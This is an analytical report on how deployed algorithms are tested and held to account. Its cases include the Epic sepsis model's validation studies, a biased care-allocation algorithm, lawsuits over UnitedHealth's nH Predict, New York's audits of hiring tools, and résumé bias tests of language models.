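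Police arrested innocent people long before facial recognition existed, often because a witness was mistaken. A fair test would compare facial recognition cases with investigations of similar crimes that don't use it. If those investigations lead to wrongful arrests as often, giving up facial recognition would not reduce them.

The software has improved. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 algorithms and found that they were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white men, according to Lazzaro. Biometric Update reports that the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between groups. Seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black, as were all three in Detroit. Biased software is one possible reason. Others are that Detroit's population is mostly Black and that Black people are overrepresented in mugshot databases because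 police arrest them more often for minor offences.

More accurate software should produce fewer false matches, but it would not ensure that officers check alibis. It also would not have helped Lipps, because the police searched with the wrong photo.

### Bans and warrant rules

More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition, according to Yu and Wessler. A ban removes the risk from a force's own searches, along with any benefit. But the Post found that officers in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. An effective ban would have to cover those requests too.

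Bans on police facial recognition can be temporary. Lazzaro reports that Virginia and New Orleans have reversed theirs. Bans also do little for people whom police have already identified with the technology. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee's police no longer use it, but cases that involved it are still in the courts.

Indiana's statute regulates the arrest rather than the search. Yu and Wessler describe it as similar to Detroit's rule that a match and a line-up are not enough for a warrant. Unlike a settlement, a statute covers every force in the state, including those that have never had a scandal, and stays in force until legislators repeal it. The court's power to enforce Detroit's settlement ends in June 2028, after which the city could ask its police board to relax the rules.

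A warrant rule works only if the judge knows about the facial recognition search. The ACLU says Maryland police concealed their reliance on the technology when they sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest. Police who do that in Indiana could break the statute without the judge noticing. New Jersey requires police to tell defendants when an investigation has used facial recognition, according to BridgeDetroit. This gives defence lawyers a chance to catch violations, though usually only after the arrest.

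Indiana is also better placed than Detroit to find out whether a warrant rule makes searches safer. If all its police forces reported their searches, the resulting arrests and the reasons for any dropped charges, the state could collect data on several hundred searches far sooner than Detroit, which now runs nine a year.

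## Performance studies of prediction tools in hospitals and health insurance

Researchers can use hospital records to count a sepsis prediction tool's misses as well as its false alarms, because doctors usually diagnose sepsis eventually, whether or not the software warned them. Misses by face-matching software are harder to count, because police seldom find out which culprits it overlooked. Two studies, published in 2019 and 2021, used health records to check prediction tools already in wide use, and both found serious errors.

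### Missed sepsis at Michigan

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in 2021, covering 38,455 stays at their own medical centre, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. These figures imply that about seven in eight stays with an alert did not involve sepsis.

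Sepsis models are commonly measured by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

The gap arose partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. The Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from federal health agencies, while Epic used billing codes. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but billing codes alone were too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients.

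*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, which may have contributed to its poor results. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score and can trigger an alert. If the hospital later bills for sepsis, a test against billing codes counts that alert as a correct prediction, even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis. A test that excludes every alert issued after the patient meets the clinical criteria is much harder to pass.

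Doctors and nurses were watching the same patients, so they could have diagnosed cases the model missed. The 67% is therefore an error rate for the model, and nobody knows how many patients those errors harmed. False alarms are more certain to add work, because staff have to deal with each one.

An error rate also doesn't show whether anyone acts on it. Epic released a second version in November 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms, but hospitals were slower to respond. Michigan used version 1 for its alerts until it switched to version 2 in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

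Some of the organizations that kept version 1 may have had good reasons. Version 2 works best after training on a hospital's own records, which takes staff and money, and a hospital that drops version 1 without a replacement may have no automatic warning. But any organization that kept version 1 after 2021 without testing it accepted a risk it could have read about.

### Cost in place of need

Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

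The algorithm's developer wanted to predict who would need care, but medical records contain no single measure of need. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict costs, which the records do contain. Black patients had less access to care, however, and untreated illness adds very little to a health system's costs. As a result, the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients, even though it did not use race to lower anyone's score.

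If two people each need $10,000 worth of treatment next year, one may get all of it while the other, who can't easily get time off work or reach a clinic, gets only $6,000 worth. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first person higher, and a programme that accepts everyone with predicted costs above $8,000 will turn away the second, who is already getting too little care.

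A hospital could have checked this algorithm's accuracy every month and found nothing wrong, because it predicted cost well. More data or a better algorithm would not have helped. Someone had to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness to find the error, and then change what the algorithm predicted, which Argyris would call double-loop learning.

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and it reduced the measured bias by 84% in the developer's data. The developer could make this change because the researchers had identified the cause and the health records needed for a better target already existed. The 84% figure comes from a test on past data, which can't show how many health systems adopted the new version or whether their patients got more help.

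### Different results at different hospitals

Other hospitals could have read the Michigan study and still not known how well the sepsis model worked on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of version 1 had found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest is as good as Epic had said. Researchers were still publishing new tests years later. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the model in two county emergency departments.

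Version 2 still varies, though less than version 1. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. For each system, they calculated the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
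| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is more complicated and harder to predict. The same score also meant something different at each site. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

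Most alerts were false at all four systems, because sepsis is uncommon. In 10,000 visits at Michigan, about 410 patients would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 246 (60%) of them. It would also wrongly flag 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630 people. Version 2 is still a clear improvement. When version 1 was set to flag the same 60% of sepsis patients, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

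The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if a blood count isn't ready. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted, the model would have given advance warning in only about 42% of cases. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, since no model can warn in advance of sepsis that a patient already has on arrival.

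These four health systems come closest to an example of hospitals that replaced a failing tool and checked that the new one was better. They could check because they kept version 1 running silently on the same patients as the new version, had researchers on hand to compare the two, and agreed on one definition of sepsis. The example is imperfect because version 1 seems to have been weak from the start, and monitoring should also catch models that start out well and get worse as patients or treatments change.

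The comparison may make version 2 look more accurate than it is. Version 2 was sending the alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. Selective feedback is still possible, because patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated would not appear as cases. The study also was not designed to find out whether version 2 saves lives.

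Hospitals also have trouble learning from one another because developers publish little. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with Epic as the source for the company's accuracy figures on version 2, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the model can't look up that source. If a contract treats the model as a trade secret, the hospital may also be unable to publish problems it discovers later.

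### How many hospitals check

If results differ this much from place to place, each hospital needs to test its own tools. Paige Nong and colleagues published the first national study of how many do. About 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, only 61% had tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, Nong said in Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025).

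A newer, more encouraging federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes between hospitals that checked most of their models and those that checked only a few.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that checked | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
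|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

Nong's figures are close to the 2023 shares for all or most models, which probably explains why they are so much lower than those in the last column. On either measure, many hospitals use at least one model they have never checked. The share of hospitals that checked at least some of their models hardly changed between the two years, so most of the progress came from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more.

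The survey probably overstates how well hospitals check. It went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer, and 21% of respondents did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. About half of the hospitals did not respond. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size and type, but hospitals that take testing seriously may be more willing to respond. A hospital could also truthfully say it had checked the cost algorithm's accuracy without ever comparing the algorithm's scores with how sick patients were.

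Hospitals that build their own predictive models are more likely to test them than hospitals that use a model from their records supplier, and hospitals with higher profit margins are also more likely to test, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This makes repeated harms harder to prevent, because 80% of hospitals with predictive AI use models from their records supplier. A fault in one of these models affects many hospitals at once, and those with the least money are the least likely to notice it.

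Three quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same financial models. Having several groups accountable could also mean that each assumes another has done the work, or that nobody is clearly in charge, as at HMRC.

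These surveys cover only predictive models. Many hospitals also use generative AI, for example to write up consultations or draft replies to patients. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but to find an invented symptom in a note, someone has to compare the note with a recording of the visit.

### Recalls and accreditation

A regulator can make every hospital deal with a fault at the same time by overseeing a recall. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that many faults emerge soon after hospitals start using a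 device.

Three recalls per affected device could mean that developers keep failing to fix the same fault, or that they look harder for faults once they have found one. The counts leave out many prediction tools inside health record systems, and the agency has never reviewed those tools. No recall or similar action forced hospitals to stop using version 1 of the sepsis model.

Accreditation could cover those tools, because it applies to the hospital and not just the product. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends that hospitals test tools locally, monitor them after launch and report safety problems confidentially so others can learn from them. The guidance was voluntary, so it probably had the most influence on hospitals already inclined to test.

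### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A hospital that misses a case of sepsis has a sicker patient to treat, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for care saves money unless the patient objects. Outsiders learn about the errors of insurers' prediction tools mostly from appeals and lawsuits.

The best-known dispute is over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million other patients in a database. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. UnitedHealth used the tool in Medicare Advantage, a taxpayer-funded programme in which private insurers cover mostly older people.

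Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family paid for his care for almost a year after that, until he died. His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota.

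The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth alleges that the company told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the number of days nH Predict had projected, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, UnitedHealth maintains that only medical directors make coverage decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, since a medical director can approve a denial that staff have prepared to meet a target.

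If the allegation is true, the target would also make nH Predict look more accurate than it is. Suppose the tool projects a stay of 17 days, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. A patient who can't afford to stay longer goes home, so the recorded stay is 17 days. An auditor comparing projected with actual stays would find a perfect match, even if the patient needed another month.

### What appeals hide

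The plaintiffs allege that patients appeal only about 0.2% of denials and win about 90% of those appeals. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, while the insurer could say that it had confirmed errors in just 0.18% of its denials. Neither figure measures the error rate across all denials, because nobody has reviewed the other 99,800.

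| If this share of the denials without an appeal were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Successful appeals on record |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 180 | 180 |
| 10% | 10,160 | 180 |
| 50% | 50,080 | 180 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 180 |

Applying the 90% to everyone is justified only if the people who appeal are typical of those who don't, and they probably aren't. Patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a supportive doctor or a relative who can handle the paperwork, so the denials that nobody appeals may be wrong less often. But some of the sickest patients are the least able to appeal, and many of their denials may be wrong. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor sent in missing records, so the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

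The evidence for both alleged figures is weak. The complaint takes the 0.2% from a study of insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act in 2021, not Medicare Advantage plans. It alleges the 90% only "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiffs think it is true but can't yet prove it.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2024 patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Far more people appeal than the complaint suggests, but out of every 100,000 denials, 88,500 were not appealed and about 9,300 were reversed. For 2025 the reversal rate was 67%, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. The drop may reflect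 an improvement or a difference in how appeals are counted, since the 2025 figure comes from data that insurers have only recently had to publish.

None of these averages is specific to nH Predict. *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care*, by the health research group KFF, found that insurers refuse care after a hospital stay at substantially higher rates than other care. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $16,000 in 2023. If an insurer wrongly refused 100 such stays, and 12 patients appealed and won, it would still avoid paying about $1.4 million for the other 88.

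### Three years in court

The patients sued in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether nH Predict led to wrongful denials. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its policies, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the tool was meant to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

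In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with regulators. The patients objected in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late. At that point the expert reports were still to come, and the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients. Potter described the case as still in progress at the end of September.

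The patients might win their lawsuit without the tool's error rate becoming known. The remaining claims are about whether UnitedHealth gave its customers the kind of review it had promised. The court could rule against the company on those claims without deciding how many of the denials were medically wrong.

Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool. Joanne Barrows and Susan Hagood filed their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) four weeks after the case against UnitedHealth began. If the allegations are true, both insurers caused the same harm. Humana may not have repeated UnitedHealth's mistake, because the two used the tool over much the same period. But the journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the problem in STAT in March 2023, so any wrongful denials after that would count as repeats at both companies.

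Medicare's administrators could estimate the error rate without waiting for either case. They could draw 400 denials at random from those that nobody appealed and have independent doctors review the files without seeing the tool's projection. That would give the share of those denials that were wrong to within about five percentage points. The figures insurers now publish can't be used for this because they combine all kinds of care and don't show which services the insurers refused.

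## Audits of hiring tools and government algorithms

How much an audit can reveal, and whether anything changes afterwards, depends on who chooses the questions, who sees the data and who has to act on the answers. Most audits of AI systems leave the deployer much more control than insurers would have if Medicare's administrators checked a random sample of denials. Insurers would then have no say in which files the doctors read.

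| Audit | Who chooses the scope | Who sees the data | Who must act on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The deployer or developer | Its own staff | Managers, if they want to | Amsterdam's bias tests of Smart Check |
| Commissioned | The client, above any legal minimum | A paid auditor, as far as the client allows | Usually nobody | Bias audits of hiring tools in New York |
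| Regulatory | A regulator or public auditor | Officials with legal powers to demand it | The audited body usually has to respond | The National Audit Office's report on HMRC |
| Uninvited | Researchers or journalists | Outsiders, who see only what they can obtain or test | Nobody | Tests of commercial face analysis |

New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, but the law lets the company that commissions an audit choose and pay the auditor.

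### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out these duties.

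The auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of applicants the tool selects, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This rule of thumb is called the "four-fifths rule", and a low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

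Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the tool advances 170 of them.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |
| Black men | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |
| Black women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |

The tool advances 85 of the 200 men and 85 of the 200 women, so the ratio by sex is 1. The ratio by race is also 1. White women and Black men do much worse, but this is visible only when sex and race are combined, which is why the law requires auditors to report the combined groups.

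Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool counts how many people in each group scored above the median. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women did, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio falls to 0.33, but the published audit would still show 0.92.

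### What employers decide for themselves

New York City's AI hiring law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Under the second condition, a score that counts for 40% of a decision is covered if three other criteria count for 20% each, but not if an interview counts for the remaining 60%. Nobody outside the company can easily check these weights.

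Employers also choose their auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the tool's developer, or have a financial interest in either, but still depends on clients for fees. In a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, DCWP's page for the draft rule, a member of the public warned that this could lead an unregulated auditor to favour large clients.

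Employers have almost as much freedom in choosing the data. An employer may limit the audit to a certain period or region if it explains why, and may combine its records with those of other employers that use the same tool. If it has too little real data, it may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. It may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

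Most importantly, Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, according to DCWP, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law places no duties on the tool's developer.

Employers had reasons to want a light rule. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and could not process them without data analysis. Another commenter argued that people who skim a CV for ten seconds are biased too, and that nobody audits them. That is a good reason to audit human recruiters as well, but it does little to justify poor audits of software.

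### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law or ignoring it. They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

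The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. This is less likely to explain the shortage of audit reports, because employers have to publish those. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ for shops or warehouses.

The published results looked excellent, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

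Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. A company that publishes a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs their first evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost much more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation ($1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year).

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result of nine in 386, which counted individual ratios rather than whole audits. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio has a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports will contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups, so a single one is a reason to look more closely at the tool.

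Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for every audit that disclosed the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure would be 28%.

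A few audits could not have detected bias. Some of these used invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator, so the results did not show how the tool treats people. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data reliability among the law's problems. Their company sells audits, so they have a reason to want stricter rules, but they also have experience of how the current ones work.

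### Enforcement by complaint

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper reports that the audit described enforcement as "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

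Even the larger number leaves out the employers most likely to be breaking the law, those that had posted no audit. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published one, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that performs these audits.

The city relied on complaints to find such employers but received few. State auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The city also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer never told them it used one. This is another example of selective feedback, because the employers that best hide their tools generate the fewest complaints.

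DCWP was poorly equipped for the job and may never have wanted it. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

After the state's audit, DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review published audits more carefully. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violators whom nobody had reported, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Argyris would probably have called this single-loop learning, because the city agreed to handle complaints better without questioning whether it should depend on them.

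The agency has since changed a good deal. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given him more money, more staff and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools in case he investigates. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's plan for regulating AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws. The best sign of real change would be DCWP questioning employers that have posted no audit.

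### Tests with invented résumés

An impact ratio cannot show why two groups fare differently. If the women who apply for a job have more experience than the men, a tool that is biased against women could still select both at the same rate. Researchers can avoid this problem by submitting the same résumé under different names, so that any difference in scores must come from the name.

Amazon's hiring tool is a well-known example of bias in résumé screening. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained it on ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's club", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers corrected these faults but could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways, and the company abandoned the project.

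Many employers now use large language models to read résumés. In tests in 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues gave five models about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

In the same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found larger gaps when they made the task more realistic. Telling a model to avoid discrimination worked well in simple tests, but not reliably once they added details such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The models then favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. A 12-point gap can break the four-fifths rule, depending on how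 selective the employer is. Interview rates of 50% and 38% give a ratio of 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold, while rates of 90% and 78% give 0.87.

Amazon's tool learned from the company's own history to prefer men, while the newer models' preferences came from their general training and changed with the instructions. An employer that checks only for the old bias against women could therefore miss a bias against men, and one that tests a model without its own prompts could miss both. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the figures are out of date, but they are still a good reason to test each new version the way the employer will use it.

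Tests that change only the name on a résumé can also miss bias. Both versions list the same college and clubs, so such a test would not have caught Amazon's tool penalizing résumés that contained the word "women's". Testing the software alone can't show how many applicants lose an interview, because that depends partly on whether recruiters follow its advice.

### What happened to the companies that researchers named

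The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from audits of face-analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an uninvited audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's sex from photos. The software was very accurate for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' products after the companies had released updates. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. Amazon's software was wrong for 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's for 22.50%.

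The comparison is not a proper experiment, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the same way the year before, and they might have been improving quickly from an even worse start. But Amazon's error rate in the second test was close to the worst rate among the named companies in the first, so it is unlikely that the whole industry had solved the problem. The named companies also knew which photos the researchers used, and could have improved more on those photos than on others.

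The study measured developers rather than the organizations that deployed their software. The researchers could easily repeat their test on each company's updated product, but they did not examine whether any customer had used the software more carefully or whether fewer people had been harmed. An employer's hiring process is much harder to retest from outside because the result depends on the employer's cut-offs, instructions and recruiters. Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* that turning audits into accountability was still difficult.

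### Public auditors and government algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using, and only three met all its basic requirements. The other six had problems ranging from weak security to a risk of bias. In 2024 the court surveyed far more systems and found that government organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they reported. Because of its broader scope, the survey does not show whether officials had fixed those six algorithms, but it suggests that risk assessment had not become routine across government, even after the childcare scandal.

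New York's auditors have had trouble finding out which AI systems agencies use. In April 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that the state's technology office had no inventory of the AI its agencies used, more than a year after it had issued an AI policy. He also complained that the policy let agencies decide for themselves what counted as responsible use (Bay News 9, *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI*, 2025). A 2026 state audit criticized New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which may mean that agencies are being more open, using more AI, or both.

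A follow-up audit can show whether an organization acted on earlier recommendations. The New York City Comptroller conducted one of the Equal Employment Practices Commission, which checks whether city agencies treat staff and applicants fairly. The commission had disagreed with two of the original audit's three recommendations and had not responded to the third, but the follow-up found that it had carried out all three. It had also audited 27 agencies it had previously missed. An auditor who relied on the commission's written reply would have expected it not to carry out the recommendations. The case involved only one small commission and no algorithms, so it is not much evidence.

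### False assurance and usable evidence

Critics argue that weak audits are worse than none because they let a company present an untested tool as fair. Evidence from New York offers some support for this. In 2023 news outlets reported that companies there would have to prove their software was not sexist or racist, although the law has no pass mark. One developer claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

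Defenders of audits can argue that even a poor one creates a record. Applicants who sue over screening software, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, need figures about other applicants that only the employer or developer holds. Wright and colleagues point out that the federal agency responsible for job discrimination would normally get these figures only after someone complained. Employers' reluctance to publish bad audits suggests that their lawyers take the threat of lawsuits seriously.

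That reluctance also limits the defence, because an audit is useful as evidence only if someone outside the company can obtain it, and companies are most likely to withhold the most useful ones. Federal regulators may also have less interest in using audits. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a federal memo from June 2026 that argued against enforcement based on unequal outcomes, which are what an impact ratio measures.

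The New York audits have probably given more assurance than they should have, but the remedy is to change who controls them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. That would make it harder to hide a bad result, though an employer could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution to that problem with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that emissions were just within the limit. In a randomized experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund and knew that others might recheck the measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and their factories cut pollution.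 A city could run the same experiment with hiring tools.

### Hiring rules at the end of 2026

Most of the newer laws do not follow New York in requiring an independent audit.

| Place | Status | Bias testing |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly independent audit, with no pass mark |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | No audit, but AI must not have a discriminatory effect |
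| California | Civil rights rules in force since October 2025 | No audit, but testing can count as evidence |
| Colorado | Starts in January 2027 | No audit |
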